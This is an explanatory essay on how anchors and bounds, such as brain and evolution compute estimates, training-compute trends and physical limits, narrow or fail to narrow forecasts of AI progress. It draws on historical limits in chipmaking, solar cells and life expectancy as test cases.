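# When upper and lower bounds constrain forecasts of AI progress

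## What are anchors and bounds in an AI forecast?

A forecast of AI progress estimates when AI systems will reach a stated milestone. The two milestones forecasters mostly use are artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, and transformative AI, which changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters give a probability distribution over dates, called a timeline, and often summarise it by its median, the year by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. The dates depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116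 for the full automation of labour.

Many forecasters estimate when AI will reach a milestone by reasoning from limits. They ask how much computation a human brain performs, how far physics allows chips to improve, how much electricity and money the industry can obtain, or how fast an economy can absorb a new technology. Some of these limits narrow the range of plausible dates, while others are true but leave the range unchanged, and it takes some work to tell which are which.

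### Counting computation

Much of the argument concerns computation, because researchers can count it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures its speed. A year contains about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so confusing the two for a year-long computation gives an error of a factor of about 30 million. Brains do not use floating-point arithmetic, and according to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), any FLOP/s figure for a brain is a rough translation.

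The numbers are so large that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so three OOMs is a factor of 1,000.

Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer uses to train a model. For a language model it comes from a short multiplication. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while the model processes a large body of text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes a prediction, and about four more while the training program works out how to correct it. That accounting, as in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), gives a rule of thumb:

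training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by 6 gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier, which puts the estimate for GPT-3 between 2.6 and 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a range of about a fifth of an order of magnitude.

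Five years later xAI trained Grok 4 with roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much. It is the largest run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Larger runs may well exist, because developers often disclose too little for a direct estimate and Epoch AI then infers the figure from a model's performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for leading language models since 2020 at fivefold, or 0.7 OOMs, a year. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year, while the chip performance a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold.

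Better methods also get more out of each FLOP. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Researchers can also measure it as the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes both measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate of a two- to sixfold gain a year. This rate may depend on spending too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated gains from 2017 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, the switch from older recurrent networks to the transformer design and a rebalancing of model size against training data. Both changes help more at larger scale. If that analysis is right, some of the apparent algorithmic progress is a by-product of bigger budgets and would slow if budgets stopped growing.

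Effective compute combines the two trends by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a chosen base year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses it as the key input to AI development. The result depends on the base year and the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved threefold every year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP counts as about 1.2 × 10²⁹ in 2020 terms, since 3⁵ is 243. At a twofold rate the answer is 1.6 × 10²⁸, and at a sixfold rate it is 3.9 × 10³⁰. Ordinary disagreement about algorithmic progress over five years therefore changes the estimate by more than two OOMs, apart from any uncertainty about the brain.

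### Requirement, supply and the date they meet

In a compute-based forecast, the forecaster estimates how much training compute the milestone requires, given the algorithms of some base year, and projects how much effective compute developers will be able to use in each future year. The forecast date is the year in which the projected compute reaches the requirement.

The method is older than modern AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts that in 1970 the statistician I. J. Good took an existing estimate of the brain's size, about 10¹² neurons, assumed that electronic components would keep shrinking, and projected an "intelligent machine" for 1993, plus or minus ten years. The best-known recent example is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report on transformative AI (TAI) for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It derives the requirement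 from comparisons with the brain and with evolution. For the supply half, Cotra separately projects algorithmic progress, the price of computation, and developers' willingness to spend, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report.

The arithmetic that joins the halves is simple. Let R be the requirement, S the compute of today's largest run, and g the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Then

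years to wait = log₁₀(R ÷ S) ÷ log₁₀(g)

Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI needs 10³⁰ FLOP with 2025 algorithms. Starting from Grok 4, the gap is a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 OOMs. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms don't improve, closing the gap takes 4.7 years, until 2030. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reproduces figures from John Crox in which raw compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, for a combined 10.7-fold. At that rate, closing the gap takes 3.2 years, until 2028. Crox's rate for raw compute draws on projections for the next few years as well as past data, and is lower than the trend since 2020.

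The formula also implies that even a large error in the requirement moves the forecast date rather little when effective compute is growing quickly. Overestimating the requirement by a factor of 1,000 makes the forecast about three years too late if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and about ten years too late if it doubles each year.

Compute stops being the obstacle on the date when the lines cross, but other obstacles may remain. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who defends Cotra's method, concedes this in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Developers also need researchers, experiments and a way to give a model huge numbers of attempts at the hard task, and that last need could prove prohibitive. On the other hand, a breakthrough in algorithms could produce the forecast AI well before the lines cross.

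### How an anchor turns into a bound

An anchor is a known quantity that a forecaster uses as a reference point for an unknown one. A bound is a claim that the unknown quantity does not lie beyond some value. People easily mistake one for the other because the same number can serve as both.

If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Used as an anchor, this lifetime figure is a starting estimate of the compute that transformative AI requires, and the forecaster has to justify any correction to it. Cotra moves the central estimate up by three orders of magnitude, partly because GPT-3 had already processed roughly a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading without being transformative. The lifetime figure is not an upper bound, because xAI used 500 times as much compute on Grok 4, which was not transformative either. Nor is it a lower bound,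 because a machine's requirements can be quite different from an animal's, as an aeroplane's are from a bird's. By the same reasoning, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical paper that still treats the brain as the best starting point, allows that early AGI might need far less compute than a brain performs, or far more.

Of the anchors, evolution has the strongest case for being treated as an upper bound. Cotra estimates that all the nervous systems in the history of animal life, from the first neurons to modern humans, performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Using this number as an anchor means guessing that training will take about as much computation as natural selection did. Many readers also treat it as an upper bound, reasoning that evolution produced intelligence with this much computation and without foresight, so engineers who can copy or improve on the process will need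 no more.

That step depends on two further premises. The first is that engineers could reproduce the parts of the process that mattered, including the physical world in which animals lived and died, which a computer would have to simulate. The second is that evolution's success was not a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, question the second premise. Any species that asks how hard intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did evolve, even if that happened on only one planet in an astronomical number. Evolution on Earth could therefore have used far less computation than evolution would usually need to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom also note that evolution demonstrates one route to intelligence, which need not be the only route or the easiest. So if the argument works, it gives an upper bound on the computation required, but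 no reason to think that engineers need anything close to 10⁴¹.

Cotra treats evolution as a soft bound, meaning that Cotra judges a value beyond it unlikely, and gives about a 10% chance that the requirement with 2020 algorithms is higher. Cotra considers 25% defensible but sees no good case for 50%. Most bounds in AI forecasting are soft, whereas a hard bound follows from a physical law or a proof, and nothing can cross it while its assumptions hold.

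### Four kinds of bound

A bound can apply to the requirement or to the supply, and it can limit either one from above or from below.

| Kind of bound | The claim | What follows for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Upper requirement bound | The milestone needs at most this much compute | A latest date, if supply keeps growing and compute is the main obstacle |
| Lower requirement bound | The milestone needs at least this much compute | An earliest date |
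| Supply ceiling | Developers cannot obtain more than this much by a given year | A date after which progress slows |
| Minimum on supply growth | Compute will grow at least this fast | A latest date for reaching a given scale |

Karnofsky relies on upper bounds on training requirements when he uses Cotra's report. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford almost any training run that the brain-based estimates call for, and by 2100 a run that uses as much computation as evolution did. Karnofsky would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, and he gives it a 50% chance by then and a two-in-three chance by 2100. His surprise alone would suggest 60–65% for 2060, but he lowers the figure because a claim this large carries a burden of proof.

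Cotra derives a lower bound on the compute needed to train transformative AI from AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II and took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If that much were enough, some company would presumably have built transformative AI already. Cotra therefore assigns about zero probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP. The same argument counts as progressively weaker evidence against requirements up to 10²⁷ FLOP, and as no evidence beyond that. A lower bound based on 2020 algorithms no longer holds once better algorithms arrive, but an upper bound stays valid because the old methods remain available.

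Training time provides a supply ceiling. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Runs cannot lengthen forever, so this growth could slow after 2027. But developers could respond by using more chips at once, and then the ceiling would never become a binding limit, meaning one that slows progress before the forecast event happens.

Lower bounds on supply growth get less attention than upper bounds, though the evidence for them is easy to find. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so we can already learn a good deal about supply in 2028 from today's construction sites. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by January 2028, against 1.5 million at the largest site today. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number formats common in training.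 Running for 90 days at a third of its peak speed, Hyperion would deliver about 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times the total used to train Grok 4. If Meta finishes on schedule and uses the site that way, a training run of that size could be finished by the spring of 2028. Neither condition is certain, so this bound is soft too.

How far a bound moves a forecast depends on how much probability the forecast placed beyond it. Cotra's lower bound removed about 30% of the probability from the estimate anchored to a human lifetime, because much of that estimate lay at low values. The same bound, with the same support, removed about 10% from one of the other estimates and less than 5% from each of the rest. Similarly, a sceptic who thought that transformative AI might need 10⁶⁰ FLOP would have to revise their forecast a great deal to accept the evolutionary limit of 10⁴¹, while a forecaster who already expected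 the answer to fall between 10²⁸ and 10³² could accept it without changing their dates.

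## What makes a bound informative?

A bound narrows a forecast only if it meets five conditions. It must hold for the system in question and fall within the range the forecaster considered plausible. It must limit the quantity that drives the outcome, and there must be no substitute that avoids the limit. Finally, progress must reach the bound within the forecast period.

### Five tests

A bound can be true and still not apply to the case at hand. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives the example of Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. Software developers still work this out for ordinary programs when they review code, as do teachers when they mark programming exams. The theorem rules out a method that never fails on any program, but code review doesn't need such a method, so the theorem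 doesn't show that AI cannot check software.

The bound must also fall within the range the forecaster considered plausible. Telling a 70-year-old that nobody lives past 200 is accurate, but it doesn't change how long they expect to live. The physicists Lloyd and Krauss used basic physical constants to calculate how long Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could last, and got 150 and 600 years. The semiconductor industry's roadmap at the time gave a figure of 10 to 20 years. Anyone who roughly believed the roadmap already thought a 150-year run very unlikely, and Markov considers both physical limits too loose to constrain practical computers.

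Some bounds are uninformative because they limit a quantity that has little effect on the outcome. A car's top speed is an upper limit on its average speed across a city, but the trip time depends mostly on traffic lights. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 observation that speeding up one step of a program usually does little for the whole. Suppose a step that can never get faster takes 5% of a program's running time. This matters little at first, but once engineers have made everything else 19 times faster, the step takes up half of the remaining time and largely determines how much faster the program can get. So a limit that hardly matters today can matter a great deal later. A forecaster who treats compute as the driver of AI progress has to consider whether experiments or data could become the slow step.

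Engineers who run into a limit usually get round it by substituting something else. Chip makers, for example, print circuits with light, and optics limits how small a spot a lens can form. Even with the best lenses, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres should not print features much below 69 nanometres (193 divided by 2.8). Manufacturers still used it for chip generations labelled 45 down to 22 nanometres, and later 14, by distorting the stencil the light passes through so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. The law of optics still held, but the limit had also rested on the mistaken assumption that the stencil must look like the picture it prints. Markov argues that understanding a limit's assumptions is a key to getting round it.

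To be informative, a bound must also take effect within the period being forecast. A car with fuel for 600 kilometres has a limited range, but the limit doesn't affect a trip of 200. Heat did limit processor clock speeds within the forecast period. Industry estimates had predicted 10 gigahertz by the 45-nanometre generation, but heat limited that generation to 3 to 4 gigahertz. Intel had cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. Similarly, an upper bound on the compute that transformative AI needs guarantees nothing about 2035 if developers won't have that much compute until 2050.

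### Measuring how much a bound removes

Information theory provides a natural measure for the second test. Learning that an event of probability p has occurred gives log₂(1/p) bits of information (Scarlett 2025, *CS5275 Lecture 8*, lecture notes). For example, learning how a fair coin landed gives one bit, and learning something that was already certain gives none. Up to the choice of unit, this is the only continuous formula in which less likely events carry more information and the information from independent events adds up.

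Learning that a bound holds is an event of this kind. If the forecaster gave a share q of the probability to values beyond the bound, then the event "the value lies within the bound" had probability 1 − q, and the bound supplies

information = −log₂(1 − q) bits

Suppose a forecaster thinks that transformative AI requires between 10²⁷ and 10⁴¹ FLOP and spreads the probability evenly across the 14 orders of magnitude, about 7% each. An upper bound of 10⁴⁰ rules out one of the 14 and provides about 0.11 bits of information. A bound of 10³⁴ rules out half the probability and provides 1 bit. A bound of 10³⁰ leaves three of the 14 and provides 2.2 bits. A bound of 10⁴⁵ provides no information, even if it is proven, because the forecaster had already ruled out values above 10⁴¹.

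By the same calculation, Cotra's lower bound of 10²³ FLOP provided about 0.5 bits of information for the estimate based on a human lifetime, because it removed about 30% of that estimate's probability. It provided 0.15 bits for the estimate that lost 10%, and under 0.08 bits for each of the others.

Bits from several bounds add up only if each bound is scored against the distribution that the earlier ones left. After a cap at 10³⁴, a floor at 10³⁰·⁵ rules out half of the remaining probability and adds another bit, while a second cap at 10³⁶ adds none. Even the narrowest bound can add nothing, as a medical example in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) shows. Data from three clinicians put the probability that a patient survives between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If patients of all three have the same chance of survival,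 it must lie in all three ranges, so between 0.5 and 0.6. The other two ranges give that result without the narrowest one, 0.4 to 0.7.

The three ranges in that example can be combined only because they are assumed to describe the same number, and the same condition applies to AI. A lower bound stated in terms of 2020 algorithms and an upper bound stated in terms of 2025 algorithms describe different numbers, as do bounds on milestones with different definitions.

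### From orders of magnitude to years

Bits measure how surprising a bound is, not how much it matters. Scarlett leaves importance out of the definition because it is too subjective to quantify. A forecaster who wants a date must therefore also convert the bound into years, by dividing the OOMs still to be covered by the OOMs of effective compute gained per year.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, effective compute has recently grown about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold in earlier compute-based forecasts. (John Crox's figure for growth in raw compute alone is also 3.6, by coincidence.) Seven OOMs take about 6.8 years at 10.7-fold a year (1.03 OOMs) and about 12.6 years at 3.6-fold (0.56 OOMs).

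The table applies both conversions to the forecaster with an even spread from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹, whose median requirement is 10³⁴ before any cap.

| Cap on the requirement | Probability removed | Bits | Median date moves earlier at 10.7-fold growth | Median date moves earlier at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴⁰ FLOP | 7% | 0.11 | 0.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 10³⁷ FLOP | 29% | 0.49 | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
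| 10³⁴ FLOP | 50% | 1.0 | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 79% | 2.2 | 5.3 years | 9.9 years |

The cap at 10³⁴ lowers the median compute requirement by 3.5 OOMs, to 10³⁰·⁵. This moves the median forecast 3.4 years earlier when compute grows quickly and 6.3 years earlier when it grows slowly, though the bound supplies one bit of information in both cases. The shift is smaller under fast growth because compute crosses the same range of possible requirements in fewer years.

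Fast growth also means that even a very loose upper bound gives a near date. xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025. Starting from that figure and counting requirements in 2025 algorithms, a cap at 10³⁴ FLOP is 7.3 OOMs away, which developers would cover by about 2032 at the faster rate or 2038 at the slower one. A cap at 10⁴¹ FLOP is 14.3 OOMs away, which they would cover by about 2039 or 2051. A forecaster who accepts only the looser cap but expects fast growth therefore gets nearly the same latest date as one who accepts a cap ten million times lower and expects slow growth.

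When the gap is large, the growth rate matters more than the exact position of the bound. Replacing 10.7-fold growth with 3.6-fold delays the date by as much as raising the bound by about 85% of the remaining gap. With seven OOMs to go, that is equivalent to an error of six OOMs in the bound, and few disagreements about the right bound are that large. With only one OOM to go, it is equivalent to an error of less than one OOM, so the bound's exact position matters more.

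The fast dates assume that growth continues. Covering 14.3 OOMs at 10.7-fold a year takes almost 14 years. If raw compute supplied 3.6-fold of that each year and algorithms the rest, the largest training run at the end would use about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, nearly three million times what Meta's Hyperion site could deliver in 90 days. But growth rates change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an October 2026 entry reporting that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. The compute in a single training run can grow faster than chip sales if a developer devotes a larger share of its chips to that run, but not indefinitely. With a loose requirement bound, much of the disagreement is therefore about the supply ceilings.

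### Hard bounds, soft bounds and the chance of being wrong

The calculations so far have treated each bound as certain. That is nearly right for a hard bound, which follows from a law or a proof, if its assumptions describe the system. A soft bound rests on a judgement, which may be mistaken.

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that if a reader is only 99% sure an argument is sound, it can cut their probability for an outcome by a factor of 100 at most, even if the argument puts that probability at one in 10²⁰. The essay's main example is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would destroy the Earth. Some people in online discussions put the chance as low as one in 10²⁵ because cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions without harm. The physicists who officially examined the risk found a possible gap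 in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass through the Earth, while one made in the collider might not. They closed the gap with a different argument, based on white dwarf stars. The collider still appeared safe, but one in 10²⁵ was far too low a probability to base on the original argument.

Applied to a bound, the rule takes one line. Let c be the forecaster's confidence that the argument for the bound is sound, and q the probability that lay beyond it. If the argument is sound, nothing remains beyond the bound. If it is unsound, the forecaster is back where they started. Assuming that the argument's soundness has nothing to do with where the true value lies,

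probability left beyond the bound = (1 − c) × q

With 90% confidence in the cap at 10³⁴ FLOP, the probability of a higher requirement falls from 50% to 5%. The forecaster should scale the upper half of the distribution down to a tenth of its former height. Cotra likewise reduces the probability between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP instead of setting it to zero.

Thinning the tail changes the late dates much more than the median, which barely moves. If the cap at 10³⁴ were certain, then at 10.7-fold growth the forecaster would be 99% sure that compute would suffice by about 2032. With a 5% tail above the cap, that date moves to the late 2030s. For someone planning a pension fund or a power grid, that tail may be the part of the forecast that matters.

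A soft bound also supplies fewer bits. In general, the information is measured by relative entropy, the average base-2 logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, weighted by the new ones. For a certain bound this reduces to −log₂(1 − q). The cap at 10³⁴ supplies 0.71 bits if held with 90% confidence. At 50% confidence it supplies 0.19 bits, much less than half of what it would supply if it were certain.

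### The price of a narrow bound

Data never produce a conclusion without some assumptions, and a sharper conclusion, such as a tighter bound, usually requires stronger ones. The more an analyst has to assume to reach a conclusion, the less reason others have to believe it. The econometrician Charles Manski named this the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003).

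Stronger assumptions give narrower bounds but are less likely to hold, as a survey with missing answers shows. Suppose that 80% of the people sampled reply and 60% of those say yes, so that 48% of the sample is known to have said yes. With no information about the other 20%, who might all have said no or all have said yes, the true share lies between 48% and 68%. This range is as wide as the share of missing answers, and a bigger survey with the same response rate would not shrink it. Assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents gives a single answer of 60%, but people who refuse surveys may well be unusual. The weaker assumption that nonrespondents are no more likely to say yes than respondents gives a range of 48% to 60%.

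This is partial identification, in which data and assumptions narrow the possible values of a quantity to a range but not to a single value. Manski describes a "vast middle ground" between using the data alone and assuming enough to get one number. One advantage of assuming little is that people who disagree about stronger assumptions can still agree on the resulting wide range.

The obvious complaint about such ranges is that they are often too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran helped to propose a cautious treatment of missing answers in 1954, but played down that approach in 1977 for this reason. Manski replies that a wide range is an honest report of how little is known. Researchers may be tempted to answer an easier question instead. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski 2025) criticizes economists who cannot estimate a policy's effect on the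 population they care about, and so estimate it precisely for a narrower group that nobody had asked about. Similarly, it is easier to forecast when a training run will reach 10²⁹ FLOP than when AI will be able to do most human work, and a precise answer to the first question can be mistaken for an answer to the second. That would fail the test about the quantity that drives the outcome.

The bounds on training compute form a ladder of the kind Manski describes. The assumption that engineers can do with computation whatever evolution did gives a cap near 10⁴¹ FLOP. A cap near 10³⁰ requires a much stronger assumption, such as that a machine can learn almost as efficiently as a child. The rule for soft bounds lets us quantify the trade-off between confidence and tightness. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecaster with the even spread is 99% confident in a cap at 10⁴⁰, 60% confident in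 one at 10³⁴ and 20% confident in one at 10³⁰. Taken one at a time, the caps supply about 0.10, 0.28 and 0.09 bits, so the middle cap is almost three times as informative as either of the others. With other confidence levels the most informative cap could be different, but a bound chosen only for being safe, or only for being tight, will often be a poor choice.

Manski would object to part of this calculation because it starts from a probability distribution, which he thinks decision makers often cannot credibly supply. In such cases he reports the range without probabilities and recommends choosing the action that, at worst, falls least short of the best that could have been done. His objection is serious for AI, because the even spread from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ is itself an assumption. Anyone who states a median date still has to assume some distribution, but can at least show how the number of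 bits changes under other distributions.

### Four verdicts

The tests and the measure lead to one of four verdicts on a bound.

A bound is *violated* if the real quantity has gone past it. The optical limit on printing small features is an example, if read as a limit on what chip makers can produce. So is the human-lifetime figure, if read as the most that transformative AI could need, since Grok 4 has passed it. The law behind a violated bound may still be correct, if engineers found a way to avoid its assumptions.

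A bound is *vacuous* if it may well be true but rules out nothing that the forecaster took seriously. The 150- and 600-year limits on Moore's law are examples.

A bound is *informative* if it rules out outcomes that the forecaster had thought reasonably likely, and the number of bits measures how much it rules out. The same bound can therefore be informative to one forecaster and not to another, although whether it has been violated does not depend on the forecaster.

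A limit is *binding* if progress reaches it and slows down before the forecast event happens. The term applies mostly to supply ceilings, because progress doesn't slow down when developers' compute reaches the amount a milestone requires.

How informative a limit is depends on the time and the question. Before 2004, learning that heat would hold clock speeds to about 4 gigahertz would have been highly informative to anyone who believed the forecast of 10 gigahertz. After 2004, the limit constrained clock speeds, but it constrained a chip's total computing power much less, because manufacturers put several slower processors on one chip, which works as long as a task can be divided among them.

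## Which claimed limits held in past technology forecasts, and which failed?

Many claimed limits on chips, solar power, human lifespans and algorithms are now old enough to check. The physical laws and proofs behind them have held up. Forecasts drawn from those laws have done much worse, mostly because a law limited one way of doing something and engineers found another. Limits based on expert judgement also have a poor record. But forecasters have also predicted progress that a real limit then stopped.

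Markov distinguishes tight limits, which real systems can get close to, from loose ones, which they stay far from. Markov finds that engineers can often get around the limits of a particular technology, that limits derived from basic physics are usually very loose, and that reasonably tight limits are rare.

### Limits that engineers got round

The limit on printing chips with light comes from the physicist Ernst Abbe, who worked out in 1873 how fine a pattern a lens can resolve. Lines can be no closer together than the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens focuses. In air the aperture can't exceed 1, so light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres can print lines no closer than about 97 nanometres apart. Chip makers filled the gap between lens and chip with water, which raised the aperture to about 1.4 and lowered the limit to 69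 nanometres.

The 14-nanometre generation of chips was printed with the same light, but its name did not match the spacing of lines on the chip. Abbe's formula limits that spacing, measured from centre to centre, to at least 69 nanometres for a single exposure. In Intel's 14-nanometre chips, which went on sale in 2014, the closest wires were 52 nanometres apart. Intel built up a layer's pattern in several steps, so that no single exposure had to print lines so close together, and the formula held for each exposure. The extra steps cost money, and around 2019 manufacturers began to print their most advanced chips with 13.5-nanometre light. A forecaster could have used the limit to predict rising costs, but it gave little idea of when chips would stop shrinking.

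The forecast about leakage failed in a similar way. A transistor is a switch in which a thin insulating layer separates the part that controls the current from the part that carries it. As this layer shrank to a few atoms, more current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. In 2003, Nam Sung Kim and colleagues extrapolated from the industry's roadmap and warned that leakage could use more power than switching once chips went below 65 nanometres. In 2007, Intel changed the insulator to a hafnium compound, which could be thicker without weakening control of the current. A few years later, it raised the current-carrying part into a fin and wrapped the controlling part around it. Markov expected fins to allow several more generations of shrinking. Leakage remained a serious problem, but it did not use more power than switching.

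Solar cells show how a law can hold while what seemed to follow from it fails. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated that a cell with a single junction, the boundary inside the material where light energy becomes electric current, could convert at most about 30% of sunlight into electricity. Later calculations with the measured spectrum of sunlight put the ceiling at about 33 or 34%. A material absorbs only photons, or packets of light, above a certain energy, and any energy beyond that threshold turns into heat. A lower threshold lets the cell absorb more photons but wastes more of each one's energy. The ceiling is the efficiency at the threshold that best balances the losses from unabsorbed light and heat.

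No single-junction cell has passed the Shockley-Queisser limit in ordinary sunlight. The best of them, made of gallium arsenide, reached 29.1% in 2018. But engineers can get around the limit by stacking several materials, with the top layer absorbing the energetic photons and the lower layers the rest. In 2022 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory reported a three-layer cell that converted 39.5% of ordinary sunlight. The limit for an unlimited number of layers is about 68%, so a forecaster who wanted a bound on solar efficiency in general should have used that one.

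Even the correct ceiling on solar cell efficiency would have helped little in forecasting price. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) reports that the cost of solar power has fallen more than a thousandfold since its first commercial use in 1958. Cells then converted about a tenth of the light that fell on them, so reaching the Shockley–Queisser limit for single-junction cells could have made them only about three times as productive. Nearly all of the fall in cost came from cheaper manufacturing, which the limit does not constrain. As a bound on price, the limit therefore also fails the test of limiting the quantity that drives the outcome.

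### Limits that forecasters overlooked

Industry estimates from about 2000 that processors would reach 10 gigahertz were too optimistic. The power a chip spends on switching grows in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. For decades engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistors, so a chip of a given size could hold more of them and run them faster without getting hotter. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2004 because voltages had fallen close to the point at which transistors no longer switch off cleanly. Markov reports that voltages settled between 0.5 and 2 volts. With the voltage fixed, running a chip at 10 gigahertz instead of 3.5 takes almost three times the power, and the cooling system has to remove all of it as heat.

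The new insulators and fins stopped leakage from dominating, but they did not make voltage fall as it had before. A forecaster in 2003 would have been wrong to conclude that leakage would stop transistors from shrinking, but largely right to conclude that it would stop clock speeds from rising.

According to Markov, the 10-gigahertz forecasters assumed solutions long before anyone had developed and tested them. He gives a similar explanation for a 2004 quantum computing roadmap, which forecast 50 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by 2012. IBM announced a 50-qubit processor in November 2017, five years late. Both roadmaps in effect set lower bounds on progress, claiming that a technology would advance at least so far by a given date, and such claims deserve as much suspicion as upper bounds.

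In 1995 the Intel researcher Mark Bohr identified a limit that the industry went on to meet. He called the wiring between transistors the "real limiter" of fast chips. Wires get thinner with each generation of chips, which raises their resistance and makes them slower relative to transistors. Transistors still caused most of the delay in a chip until about 2000, but by 2014 the wires did. By then manufacturers had gone from four layers of wiring to as many as 16 to cope. At high clock speeds, a signal could no longer cross the whole chip within one clock cycle. Bohr's limit passes all five tests as a claim about the speed of a single processor.

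### Limits that rested on judgement

The limits on solar prices came from energy–economy models, which governments and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change use to compare climate policies. Many of these models contain a floor cost, a price below which solar power cannot fall in the model. Way and colleagues compared floors published between 1997 and 2020 with actual prices and found that prices had repeatedly fallen below them.

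Modellers added floor costs, along with limits on the speed of construction, to stop their models from building solar panels faster than any real economy could. Many of the models use Wright's law, under which the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of the total amount ever produced. If such a model also assumes perfect foresight and minimises the cost of the energy system, buying more panels makes them cheaper, which justifies buying still more. Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for a floor. Some floor must exist, since panels need glass, land and labour, but nobody had worked out how low it was.

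The effect on the projections was large. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 scenarios from nine modelling teams for the cost of installing solar power between 2010 and 2020. The scenarios projected an average fall of 2.6% a year, and none projected a fall as fast as 6%. Costs fell 15% a year, which over ten years brings them down to 20% of their starting level, compared with 77% at the average projected rate. The modelling teams call these numbers projections, not forecasts, but policymakers need forecasts. A simple extrapolation of Wright's law published in 2010 came much closer to the 2020 cost than any of the models.

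Demographers have also claimed limits to life expectancy, which is usually defined as the average age at which people would die if the death rates of a given year never changed. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach, and from these rates he calculated a ceiling of 64.75 years for both sexes. Life expectancy in the United States was then about 57. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) points out that Dublin had no data for New Zealand, where women outside the Maori population had reached 65.93 years in 1921, seven years before he published his limit.

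Jay Olshansky and colleagues proposed a more careful cap in 1990. They wrote that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years unless scientists found a way to slow ageing itself. The cap failed even with this exception, because Japanese women passed it in 1996, when nobody had learned to slow ageing. Olshansky and colleagues still held in 2024 that medicine had not done so.

Oeppen and Vaupel instead forecast that the highest national life expectancy for women would reach 100 in about six decades if its trend continued. It had risen almost linearly since 1840, by almost three months a year, from about 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (2020) still described the record as following this line closely. But Japanese women's life expectancy in 2020 was about 87.7 years, roughly two years less than two more decades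 at the old pace would have given.

Several later studies also find a slowdown. Olshansky and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 with data from 1990 to 2019 for eight of the longest-lived countries. Gains in life expectancy had shrunk, and they concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless ageing can be slowed, though they write that the limits "are not brick walls". In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), the biologist William Mair accepts that gains slowed but doubts how much this proves about the future. No health system had tried to slow ageing in those years, so the data cannot show whether an attempt would work.

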